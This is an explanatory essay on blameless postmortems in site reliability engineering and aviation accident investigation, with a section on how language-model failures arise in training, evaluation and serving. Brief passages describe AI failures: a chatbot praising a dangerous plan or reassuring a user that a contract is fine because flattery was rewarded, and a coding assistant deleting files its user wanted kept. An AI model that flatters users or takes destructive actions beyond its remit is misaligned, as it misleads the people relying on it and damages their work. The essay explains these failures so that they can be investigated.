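# Blameless postmortems and AI model failures: site reliability engineering and aviation as the standard

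## What is a blameless postmortem, and what is a model failure?

A blameless postmortem is a written account of an incident that looks for contributing causes and fixes without blaming any person or team. Engineers who run large online services write one after an outage, recording what broke, how long the outage lasted, how many users it affected, which conditions led to it, and what they will change. If someone typed the command that took the service down, the postmortem includes the command and explains why the tool accepted it and why typing it seemed sensible at the time. Software engineers adopted the idea from aviation and medicine, where mistakes can be fatal.

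A model failure is an output or action by an AI model that its developer did not intend and would not accept, whether or not the service was running normally. Examples include a chatbot praising a plainly dangerous plan and a coding assistant deleting files its user wanted to keep. AI companies now publish accounts of such failures and sometimes call these accounts "postmortems", a term that carries fairly definite obligations in site reliability engineering.

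### What Google's engineers write down

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is a discipline Google developed for running large services with engineering methods, and many other companies have adopted it. Its standard text is *Site Reliability Engineering* by Murphy, Beyer and colleagues (2016). The book's chapter *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to contain or resolve it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions meant to keep it from recurring.

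An appendix to the book gives an example postmortem for an imaginary Shakespeare search engine, which went down for 66 minutes during a rush of interest in a newly discovered sonnet. The outage lost an estimated 1.21 billion queries but no revenue. The postmortem attributes it to exceptionally high load combined with a resource leak that appeared when searches failed. Each of these is a contributing cause, a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. An incident usually has several, which Google acknowledges by writing "root cause(s)".

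In slides for a conference of reliability engineers, Medrano Llama (2022) begins an outage's timeline with two separate times: when a cause entered the system and when something triggered it. The start of impact, detection, escalation, mitigation and resolution follow. Months can pass between a cause entering the system and its trigger. A company that records these times for many outages can calculate how long it takes on average to notice trouble.

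Google tells its teams to decide before anything goes wrong which events call for a postmortem. The common triggers are

- downtime or degradation that users can see, beyond a set threshold;
- data loss of any kind;
- intervention by the engineer on call, such as rolling back a release;
- a resolution time above some threshold;
- a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem by hand.

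Anyone with a stake in the event may also request a postmortem. The stated reason for setting the criteria in advance is that everyone then knows when a postmortem is required. Early criteria also matter because a team that decides after the fact has an incentive to judge its own incident too small to write up. Etsy, the online marketplace, uses a looser trigger. According to its *Blameless problem solving*, the company holds a postmortem after a significant incident whose outcome surprised the people involved, with no threshold or downtime required.

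A group of senior engineers then reviews the draft. They check whether the team kept the key data, whether the impact assessment is complete, whether the analysis of causes went deep enough, and whether the action plan and its priorities are sound. Google warns that "an unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed." After review, the document goes to the widest audience that could learn from it, normally the larger engineering organisation, without any detail that might identify a user. Google keeps the finished documents in a searchable archive. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its later workbook, reports that the archive held thousands of them going back to 2009. Reading clubs discuss old postmortems, and in an exercise for new staff called the Wheel of Misfortune, engineers act out a past incident from its written record.

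The practice most often fails at the follow-up actions. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017), a guide by three Google staff, sorts these into investigating the incident, mitigating it, repairing its damage, detecting the next one sooner, making the next one milder, and preventing it. Each action needs an owner and wording that shows when the work is finished. For example, an action should be to add an alert for every case where the service returns more than 1% errors, rather than to "investigate monitoring for this scenario." Priorities run from P0, where there is a high risk that the incident will recur unmitigated if the action isn't done, to P3, where the risk is trivial. Every postmortem of an event that users noticed must contain at least one P0 or P1 action.

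The same article reports that lack of follow-up is the most common fault in the thousands of postmortems Google has conducted. High-priority actions close faster on average, but among actions still open, P1 items had been waiting almost as long as P3 items. High-priority actions that aren't completed promptly seem to lose their urgency.

### Why the account withholds blame

The best-known case for blameless postmortems in software is a post that John Allspaw, an engineering leader at Etsy, wrote in 2012 and later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Allspaw argues that the engineer closest to a failure knows things the system's logs leave out, such as what she expected the command to do, what she had assumed, what she saw on the screen, and the order in which she understood it. If she expects a reprimand, she has a reason to keep those details to herself.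 Without them the organisation cannot work out how the accident happened, so the conditions behind it stay in place and another engineer eventually meets them. Meanwhile, managers know less and less about how people really do the work, and hidden weaknesses accumulate.

Allspaw draws on the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who argues that people who cause accidents usually believe that the bad outcome is impossible, that it has nothing to do with what they are doing, or that the goal is worth the risk. They have rarely just gambled and lost. A useful investigation finds out why an action that looks stupid afterwards made sense to the person who took it. Allspaw borrows the phrase "second story" for the resulting account, in which human error is an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation, rather than the cause of the failure as in the first story.

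Another argument for blameless postmortems is that they lead to better remedies, which would be true even if every engineer were perfectly candid. If investigators conclude that an operator made a mistake, they can only replace the operator or tell everyone to be careful, and neither changes the tool, alert or procedure that the next operator will use. Google makes a similar point when it says that systems can be fixed but people can't. Lunney and colleagues suggest asking whether a new hire, or a sleepy engineer at four in the morning, could have done the same thing, and why the system allowed it.

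An inquiry stalls when it lists mistakes without asking how they came about, as a review of an Australian telephone outage shows. In 2025 a network upgrade went wrong and callers on the Optus network could not reach Triple Zero, the national emergency number. The review listed ten or so mistakes. Engineers at Nokia, the contractor, took an alert for a false alarm caused by the upgrade, and the engineers who checked the upgrade afterwards did not notice that call failures were rising. In *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), on the blog Surfing Complexity, a blogger who studies incidents called the review an example of what not to do, because its writers showed no curiosity about the reasons for the mistakes. One problem on the list was that monitoring covered emergency calls as a single national total, so a failure in one region could not stand out and even a more attentive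 engineer would have seen very little.

Allspaw drew the underlying idea from accident research and from "just culture", the rule that honest errors go unpunished while recklessness and deliberate violations do not. His post brought it to software. Google's chapter cites the post, and a commenter on The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, evidently Allspaw, says he coined the term "blameless postmortem". InfoQ's *Blameless Post-Mortems* (July 2014) described the practice as increasingly an essential fixture of any organisation's procedures. The post was influential for its argument rather than its method, which Allspaw conceded was thin when Etsy (2016) released a guide for people who run postmortem meetings.

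### One outage, two postmortems

Google's workbook explains how to write a postmortem by comparing a poor one with the real one for the same incident. Google keeps racks of proxy and cache machines, which it calls "satellites", in other companies' data centres. When a rack reaches the end of its life, automated software lists the rack's active machines and sends every machine matching the list to have its disks wiped. In this incident, the disks were wiped but a later step failed, so engineers ran the process again. The list of active machines was now empty because the first run had already dealt with them. The software treated the empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", and within minutes it had wiped every satellite machine in the world. Google's own data centres handled the user traffic during the two days that reinstallation took, and because they had spare capacity, few people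 noticed the slight delay.

The poor version names one engineer, "dylanfour", as the sole root cause. It also names two others for things that went badly, and one of its action items targets a fourth for mishandling a handover. Google, much like Allspaw, warns that colleagues who fear public shaming avoid risk and may hide facts that an investigation needs. Phrases such as "careless ignorance" add to the harm. They also take the place of evidence, since a writer who calls something ridiculous has usually not measured it.

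Other flaws in the poor version make it harder for the organisation to fix the problem. The only number it gives is the outage's duration, so nobody can estimate the size of the outage or tell later whether a repair has worked. The paragraph on causes is superficial. Nearly all the action items only reduce the consequences of an outage, and the one preventive item is to make humans less prone to error. Every item has the same priority, so a team can't tell which to do first. Two begin with words like "improve", which describe work that can never be finished. Only one item has a tracking number, and few have an owner. The document itself has four owners, when it should have a single person accountable for it.

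The remaining faults meant fewer people would read the document. The background and glossary sections are blank, so an engineer from another team would find "satellite" and "diskerase" unexplained and might well stop reading. The document went only to the team that already knew what had happened. It came out four months late, when memories had faded and, according to the workbook, people waiting for an explanation had had time to imagine one.

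The real postmortem circulated within a week of the incident's close. It defined its terms, gave cache hit ratios and traffic levels with links to the data, and named no culprit. Every action had an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that somebody could check, such as an alert that fires when more than a given percentage of machines disappears. One proposed safeguard would forbid any single operation from touching servers across certain boundaries. It would have stopped the global wipe regardless of who started the operation or what the list contained, and an investigator who settled for blaming dylanfour would have had no reason to look for it.

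### When "blameless" becomes a gag

Practitioners complain most often about how people use the word "blameless" in meetings. The Friday Deploy describes teams that shut down any mention of a person's mistake, saying their culture is blameless, and so never find the cause. Other teams also defeat the purpose of a postmortem when they write "human error", promise to take more care next time, and believe they have been kind.

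Describing a decision is different from condemning the person who made it. Allspaw's method requires engineers to give their own detailed accounts of what they did and when. An investigator can write that the release manager approved the launch on Tuesday with two failed tests in front of her, expecting the failures to be noise because the same tests had failed falsely the week before. This describes her role, her decision, the information she had and what she expected, without excusing or accusing her, and readers can then look into why the tests were unreliable.

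Google's own coaching does not always follow this. The workbook gives the example of a vice president who says someone must have known beforehand that the plan was a bad idea, and it recommends steering the conversation towards whether there were warning signs and why "we" might have dismissed them. Leaving out the "who" loses little when the cause was a slip at a keyboard. But when managers went ahead despite a warning, who had that warning is part of how the failure happened, and an account that omits it is incomplete in much the same way as one that blames dylanfour.

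Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* raises a harder objection by comparing software with aviation. Plane crashes are rare and terrible, a negligent worker may face criminal charges, and official bodies rewrite the rules afterwards. Software incidents happen weekly, most amount to something like a five-minute interruption, and the worst an engineer usually faces is a poor rating. The blog argues that protection from punishment is therefore less useful in software, and that because follow-up is also weaker, personal accountability has to fill the role regulators play in aviation. In its view, each incident should be treated as primarily one person's or one team's fault, with proportionate consequences, and sometimes none.

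Part of this is persuasive. Lunney and colleagues' figures on ageing action items support the point about follow-up. The blog's example of a firing offence is an engineer who pushes out a release during a freeze to look good in a performance review, and just culture would not protect that engineer either. The rule that there must be a single culprit is weaker. The satellite wipe required a misread empty list and missing rate limits as well as a retry, and people who must agree on one guilty party will spend the meeting deciding who it is. Even a mild penalty discourages candour, since a poor rating is enough to make somebody leave out an awkward detail. Google's process already includes a form of accountability, because a named person is responsible for the fix.

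J. Paul Reed, a consultant on incident response, takes a third position in TechBeacon's *Blameless postmortems don't work. Here's what does*. Since people blame by reflex, he wants them to admit the reflex and work around it, an approach he calls "blame aware". PagerDuty's guide *The Blameless Postmortem* repeats his point. In Reed's most telling example, a company's postmortems stayed poisonous despite every effort to improve them. The cause turned out to be a weekly meeting where a senior vice president made subordinates explain outages and "take responsibility", so they came to the postmortems to collect ammunition. How a company handles outages outside postmortems affects how candid people are in them.

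### Does it make services more reliable?

Google's first book on site reliability engineering credits postmortem culture "with confidence" for fewer outages, and the workbook claims it makes systems more reliable. Neither chapter gives a figure or a comparison, and Google was investing in many other reliability measures over the same years. The best single piece of evidence comes from an incident three years after the satellite wipe, when a similar fault drained a number of satellites. Google reports that the actions from the first postmortem had dramatically reduced the damage and its rate. The mechanism is clear in this case, because engineers had spent weeks after the first incident adding sanity checks to the automation. Still, this is one pair of incidents, described by the company that ran the programme.

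The evidence for the claim about candour is mostly anecdotal. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports that Etsy staff volunteer their errors to the whole company so that others can avoid them. Allspaw's theory predicts this, but a firm that hires open people would see it too. Reed says research supports his approach but names none. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, acknowledges that managers ask for the value of a postmortem in numbers and that a concrete answer is hard to give. Counting incidents would not settle the question, because staff who feel safe report more incidents, so the count can rise while the service improves.

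The sources best support a narrower claim, that writing a postmortem does little without follow-through. *Learning From Software Failures (2025)*, a study of software engineers, lists weak enforcement of process among the things that undermine learning, which matches Google's complaint about its own teams. None of this separates the effect of withholding blame from the effect of investigating carefully and fixing the problems found. The case for blamelessness rests on the argument about incentives, which is a good one, and on the experience of people who have tried postmortems with and without blame.

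Together with one rule that aviation adds, the practice comes down to eight norms for an account of a failure:

1. The organisation sets its triggers beforehand.
2. The account has a dated timeline of events and of who knew what.
3. It traces causes past the last person's act.
4. It explains why the checks missed the problem.
5. Fixes have owners and dates.
6. The organisation publishes the account widely.
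7. Nobody suffers punishment for an honest error.
8. Independent investigators have access to preserved evidence.

Google's engineers follow, or try to follow, the first seven. Their books have no equivalent of the eighth, and the reviewers they describe are senior colleagues from the same company.

### How a model gets from training to its users

These norms developed around servers. A large language model also runs on servers, but its behavior comes mostly from its weights, billions of numbers set during training. In the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, or fragment of text. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any document, but it is not yet a good assistant.

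Post-training is the training after this initial learning from text, in which examples and reward signals shape behaviour. The examples are sample answers for the model to imitate. Reward signals belong to reinforcement learning, where the model generates several responses to a prompt, a procedure scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score can come from people who compare two answers, from a second model that predicts what such people would prefer, or from an automatic check, for instance whether a program passes its tests. Write *x* for a prompt, *y* for a response that the model with weights θ produces, and *R*(*x*, *y*) for the score. Training then looks for

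max over θ of E[*R*(*x*, *y*)],

the weights with the highest average score, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The developer's intentions enter the formula only through *R*. If raters like flattery slightly more than they should, *R* pays slightly for flattery, and training turns that small premium into a habit.

Before release, the developer runs evaluations, which are fixed test sets or procedures that measure an ability or behaviour. Many developers also run an A/B test, in which a random share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one, and compare the two groups on measures such as thumbs-up clicks or return visits. Both methods can detect only what someone thought to measure.

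The model's weights are then copied onto many machines, sometimes with different kinds of chip, and a router sends each request to one of them. The serving software calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The harness is the surrounding software that builds the model's prompts, keeps its history and carries out its tool calls, such as running a search or editing a file. It normally puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, ahead of the user's words. Changing one sentence of the system prompt can alter the model's behaviour for every user within minutes, without any change to the weights.

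| Stage | How a failure can enter | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from text | Errors or unwanted material in the text | New training, or correction in post-training |
| Post-training examples | A habit in the sample answers that nobody noticed | Better examples and another round of training |
| Reward signal | A score that favours something the developer did not want | A return to earlier weights, then training with a new score |
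| Evaluation and A/B test | No test for the behaviour, or a launch despite a warning | A new test, or a different rule for launching |
| System prompt | An instruction with side effects | The earlier wording |
| Harness | Lost history, garbled tool results | A code fix or rollback |
| Serving | A wrong choice of token, a misdirected request | A software or hardware fix |

### Outage, serving fault, trained behaviour

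A user who asks a chatbot during an outage whether a contract is safe to sign gets an error message or no response. Google's postmortem triggers fit this case exactly, and there is no model failure to explain because the model produced no output.

A serving fault is a defect in the software or hardware that runs a trained model. A user may get an answer with stray characters, or one that is oddly worse than last week's. The model itself is unchanged, and repairing the defect restores the old quality. A fault in the harness or a badly worded system prompt also leaves the model's weights unchanged. This kind of failure can go undetected by ordinary monitoring because the servers respond on time and return replies that look normal to automated checks.

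In the last case she gets a fluent, confident assurance that the contract is fine, because agreeable answers scored well in post-training. The serving software has computed the probabilities correctly, and the weights make that answer likely, so nothing has malfunctioned. The developer can go back to older weights, train again, or add an instruction to the system prompt and hope that the model follows it.

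An engineer can often tell the last two cases apart by running the same weights on a clean reference installation, without the harness, and asking the question many times, since a single random reply is weak evidence. If the fault disappears, it is probably in the surrounding software; otherwise it is probably in the weights. The causes can also combine. For example, a new system prompt can bring out a tendency that post-training had left dormant. Working out why the weights make a particular answer likely is much harder than finding which component holds the fault.

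Reliability engineers have faced a similar problem. A chapter in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* by Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) covers how to respond to a major outage in which no single component failed. It opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. The book describes the team's postmortem as very good, thorough and clear about the sequence of events, but the chapter uses the case to argue for going beyond reacting to what broke and using the methods of safety engineering.

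When the possible failure is a trained behaviour, people may disagree about whether it is a failure. It never meets most of Google's triggers for a postmortem, but it would meet Etsy's if somebody at the company was surprised by it. Lunney and colleagues define a bug as a deviation from required behaviour. The requirement is obvious for a crashed server, but the developer of a slightly too agreeable chatbot may never have written one down.

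## How does aviation investigate accidents without assigning blame?

Aviation regulators have written down most of what they require, so people usually argue about why a flight went wrong rather than whether it did. Governments have agreed by treaty on how to investigate the cause. Their procedure differs from Google's mainly in who investigates and what protects the people who talk to investigators.

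### The treaty rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for flying, publishes its standards for investigations as an annex to its founding treaty. Under the current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and apportioning blame or liability "is not the purpose of this activity."

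Courts may still assign blame, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) states that any judicial or administrative proceedings to do so "shall be separate" from the investigation. Annex 13 therefore allows punishment, but not by the investigators. A witness can talk to them knowing that they can't punish her, though she may reasonably worry about who else will read her statement.

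Under paragraph 5.12, which appears in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), a country must not release cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and certain other records for purposes other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to this investigation and future ones. A pilot therefore can't know in advance how the authority will decide in her case.

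The country where the accident happened normally investigates. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, the country's investigating authority must be independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. Independence matters because an aviation authority may have certified the aircraft, licensed the crew or run the control tower, so its own decisions could be among the causes. The country must also protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody for as long as the investigators need it.

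The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, each have the right to send an accredited representative with advisers. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* adds that experts from a country with a special interest, such as one whose citizens died, may visit the scene and receive the facts that the investigators release. These rights bring in people who know the aircraft and make it harder for one government to suppress an embarrassing finding. If the country where the accident happened neither investigates nor delegates the job, one of the countries entitled to send a representative can ask to take over, and should go ahead if it gets no answer within 30 days.

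Under the deadlines IFALPA sets out, investigators publish facts before explanations. When an accident draws heightened public attention, they should publish a preliminary report within 30 days, with the established facts and an account of progress. They later send the draft final report to the participating countries, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for longer. Comments that the investigators reject go into an appendix, so readers can see who disagreed. The final report should be online within twelve months if possible. If it isn't, the investigators must release a progress statement on every anniversary of the accident. The final report has four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The conclusions should cover systemic causes as well as immediate ones.

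A country that receives a safety recommendation must reply in writing within 90 days, describing what it has done or plans to do or, if it chooses not to act, explaining why. Google's unfinished action items, by contrast, can sit in a tracker until people forget them.

### Companies inside the investigation

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is separate from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB's *The Party System* reports that the agency has some 400 employees and each year investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. That is more than six investigations a year per employee.

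The NTSB designates organisations as "parties" to an investigation. The FAA is automatically a party, and the Board chooses the rest, typically organisations whose staff, activities or products were involved. It accepts only people with technical knowledge that it needs. It bars anyone in a legal or litigation role, and its guidance to parties also excludes representatives of claimants and insurers. Under the same guidance, participation is a privilege that "confers no rights".

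The parties help gather the facts, and each one checks the factual report of the group it worked in. Those reports go into a public file called the docket. The Board's staff then analyse the evidence and write the final report without the parties. A party may submit its proposed findings and recommendations, but these also go into the docket, where its competitors and the victims' families can read them. Finally, the Board deliberates in a public meeting, where neither parties nor families may address it.

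The National Transportation Safety Board sensibly lets companies involved in an accident help investigate it, because the company that built a part usually understands it better than any government engineer. But that company also has the most to lose if the part caused the accident. Excluding lawyers doesn't remove this conflict of interest, since the company's engineers also depend on it for their jobs. The system relies on parties with opposed interests, such as an airline and a manufacturer, checking the same facts, and on the Board doing the analysis itself. It would be weaker in an investigation where one company held all the expertise and data.

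Federal law also bars any part of a Board report on an accident from being used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident. A manufacturer can therefore help find the cause without the Board's conclusion about it going before a jury. Under the Board's regulations, however, the investigators' factual reports can still be used as evidence, and the rule does not protect a company's own internal documents. *NTSB Investigation Process*, a trade association's summary, describes the Board's work as fact-finding with no adverse parties. Lawsuits come later and draw on many of the same facts.

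### Learning from accidents that almost happened

These investigations start after people have died or nearly died. Aviation also collects reports of smaller errors. The United States set up its reporting system in response to a crash that an earlier crew could have warned others about.

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that investigators then learned another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no channel for telling pilots at other airlines. According to Connell (2017),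 who directed the programme that followed, the information had even reached the FAA.

In the spring of 1975 the FAA announced a confidential programme for pilots to report their mistakes. Because the FAA could also suspend pilots' licences, the pilots' union objected. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the union told the FAA, "you cannot be the recipient of the information." In August 1975 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which had researchers in human factors and no power over licences. NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for the system and offers the incentive to use it.

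FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA keeps its promise of anonymity. Each report form has a strip with the reporter's identity on it. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back without keeping a copy, then removes from the report whatever might identify the people in it. The reporter ends up holding the only proof that she filed. If the FAA learns of her violation some other way and opens a case, she can produce the strip, and the FAA will then impose neither a fine nor a suspension, provided that

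- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still record that the pilot broke a rule. NASA also passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. Reports of crimes go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the NTSB and the FAA. A pilot with a mostly clean record can avoid the penalty for an honest mistake by reporting it, but not for something she did on purpose.

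NASA says its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 2.3 million reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard. NASA also says the system contributed to the 1981 rule that bans idle conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, and to the early development of the alarm that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft. The alarm does not prevent every collision, and it was working properly in both cockpits on the night of the Überlingen collision.

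### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev airliner carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona collided at night with a Boeing 757 carrying freight and two pilots from Bergamo to Brussels. All 71 people died in the collision, which happened over the German town of Überlingen. Controllers in Zurich managed that German airspace by agreement. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) led the inquiry under Annex 13, with representatives from Bahrain, Russia, Switzerland and the United States.

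Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks other aircraft through their transponders. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If a collision still threatens, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their commands so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last two minutes to the second. The times below are in Universal Time, two hours behind local time.

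| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alarm sounds at the control centre in Karlsruhe, Germany. Controllers there start ringing Zurich and fail to get through eleven times. |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller notices the conflict and instructs the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. Both aircraft go down. |
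| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev and places the other aircraft on its right. It is on the left. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew radio that they are following a TCAS descent. The controller, busy with a third aircraft, doesn't hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The controller gave his instruction 43 seconds before impact, too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and the Tupolev's crew descended while an alarm was sounding "climb". An investigator looking for culprits could have stopped at these two facts. BFU lists both as immediate causes, but most of its long report is about why they happened.

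Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest until early morning, as usually happened when traffic thinned. Managers had known about this practice and tolerated it for years. The other controller was working alone at two workstations on different radio frequencies, watching the whole of Zurich's airspace on one and guiding a late Airbus into Friedrichshafen on the other. He needed to telephone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, but technicians had taken the main phone system out of service that night and the backup had a fault. The phone trouble also kept Karlsruhe from warning him. The technicians' work had switched off the visual conflict warning on his radar as well, and nothing on the screen showed that it was off. An audible warning sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it.

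To the Tupolev's crew, descending looked reasonable. They had been watching the other aircraft on their display for more than a minute and were expecting to manoeuvre when the controller told them to descend. They had already begun to do so when the TCAS command sounded. "It says 'climb'," said a copilot who was sitting behind the two pilots and had no official function on the flight. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, which seemed to settle the question. None of the crew had ever practised a TCAS command in a simulator. Their manual ranked air traffic control first in avoiding collisions, and its table of responses described the TCAS command as a recommendation, although another page forbade any manoeuvre against it.

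The manual reflected confusion in ICAO's own guidance, which left pilots free to use their "best judgement" in resolving a conflict. ICAO's clearest warning against flying opposite to a TCAS command was in a volume of mainly technical specifications, which pilots had little reason to read. The controller could not see which commands TCAS had issued, because the equipment did not yet transmit them to the ground. TCAS could reverse a command when one crew flew the wrong way, but the conditions for a reversal were never met. Its designers had made those conditions strict so that pilots wouldn't lose trust in an alarm that kept changing.

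BFU records that the controller hadn't read the written instructions for the night's technical work, although he was required to, and that "immediately" would have been a better word than the "expedite" he used. It also records that colleagues thought him competent and that he fully answered all the investigators' questions in four interviews. The investigators called his answers an essential basis for their analysis of what happened in Zurich. The report includes what he did and failed to do, and readers can still understand why a capable person acted that way.

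The controller had already let two aircraft get too close in May 2001. Swiss investigators attributed this partly to his judgement and partly to the lack of a second controller to back him up. His employer held a half-hour debriefing, kept no record of it, and added a scale bar to the radar screens so that controllers could judge distances better. This did not address the lack of a second controller, and fourteen months later he was working alone again.

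Other crews had faced the same conflict between controller and alarm before Überlingen. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS told that aircraft's crew to climb, but the captain followed the controller. The other crew followed their own TCAS command to descend, so both aircraft descended. They narrowly missed each other, and about a hundred people were hurt in the violent manoeuvre that prevented a collision. Japan's investigators published their final report in July 2002, days after Überlingen. Even a thorough investigation that is fair to everyone involved can be too slow to help the next crew, and the pattern here closely resembles the six weeks before TWA 514.

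BFU began making safety recommendations before it finished its report. On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, it recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS command whatever a controller instructs, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In July 2003 it recommended that the Swiss regulator ensure that at least two controllers were on active duty at all times. It issued a longer list with the final report in May 2004, including a conflict warning that sounds until the controller acknowledges it and a telephone system that reroutes calls automatically when the main one fails.

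Most of these recommendations would satisfy Google's test for an action item, because anybody can check whether they have been carried out, for example whether two controllers are in the room. A few would fail, such as one asking the regulator to ensure that the company takes "appropriate action" over its safety management system, which is too vague to check. Each recommendation has a named recipient, who has a general duty to reply but no deadline for finishing the work.

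The response seems to have been serious. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the control centre, accepted the findings about its training and safety management. ICAO now holds that a TCAS command comes before a controller's instruction, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written by a pilot for other pilots. Because the report was public and detailed, outsiders could also reanalyse it. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) began by building a finer timeline from the points of view of the controller and both crews.

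Some of the evidence survived by luck. The crash destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's had stored the other aircraft's altitudes, and the computer's manufacturer helped the investigators read the damaged memory chip bit by bit. They could recover this data because they controlled the wreckage and had a legal right to the manufacturer's help.

### Who decides what counts as an honest error?

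In February 2004, three months before the report came out, a man who had lost his wife and two children on the Tupolev went to the controller's home and killed him. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Japanese courts convicted front-line staff, the trainee from the 2001 near miss and the trainee's supervisor, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010. Annex 13 permits all of these trials, since it only requires that they be separate from the safety investigation.

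Just culture is aviation's attempt to define which actions deserve punishment. The psychologist James Reason, who popularised the idea in the 1990s, thought that getting a workforce to report required both not punishing honest errors and making clear which conduct was unacceptable. A blanket amnesty would fail because colleagues resent seeing recklessness go unpunished. One test he recommended, the substitution test, is whether another person in the same position, with the same training and information, would probably have done the same thing. If so, blaming the individual achieves nothing.

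David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who took the idea into American hospitals, sorted conduct into human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. A person who makes an error deserves support, one who has drifted into a risky habit without noticing the risk needs coaching, and one who consciously disregards a substantial risk deserves discipline. Under this scheme the response doesn't depend on the outcome, so someone may be disciplined for a reckless act that harmed no one, or supported after an error that killed someone.

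Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), just culture means that front-line staff are not punished for acts that are commensurate with their experience and training. The clause limiting this protection, reproduced on *European Union Regulations*, a reference page for aviation professionals, excludes wilful misconduct. It also excludes a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure to take the care that the situation evidently required. When the European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years, it found that people were submitting more and better reports, but it also found difficulties in applying the just culture provisions.

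Such difficulties persist, according to Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, because whoever calls a risk "severe" or "obvious" does so afterwards, knowing the outcome. A risk that killed 71 people looks obvious in court. Dekker therefore asks who gets to draw the line, and each candidate has a flaw. An employer may prefer to blame a controller rather than its own staffing. A prosecutor has to consider whether there was a crime, and may know little about normal work in a control room. Fellow professionals understand the work but may go easy on one of their own.

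Überlingen supports Dekker's worry but doesn't settle what to do about it. The controller does well on Reason's test, because another controller working alone at two workstations, with a dead telephone and a screen that showed no warning, might easily have done the same. His managers are harder to judge. They made no slip, and there is no sign that they wanted harm, but they had years to notice a practice that left nobody to catch one person's mistake. The Swiss court evidently thought some of them were culpable. A safety manager might reply that future managers will now take care to know less about how the night shift really works. Both positions have merit, and the regulation, which protects front-line operators "or other persons", doesn't determine which should prevail.

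### How much credit does the system deserve?

Flying on an airliner has become far safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from investigation without blame. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, simulators improved, and manufacturers fitted alarms for terrain and for other aircraft. Regulators could also force change across the industry by grounding an aircraft type or writing a new rule, which no software reviewer can do. In a piece celebrating fifty years of its reporting system, NASA concedes that the accidents the system has prevented are "unknowable".

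Several fixes can be traced to investigators' findings. TWA 514 led to the reporting system, and the inquiry at Überlingen led to specific recommendations on staffing and alarms. In other cases the findings were not used in time. The 2001 warnings from Japan and Zurich both came early enough to help, and the investigators in both cases were competent, but no recipient acted in time. This suggests that candour is necessary, but that someone must also spread the lesson quickly and someone else must have the power to impose it.

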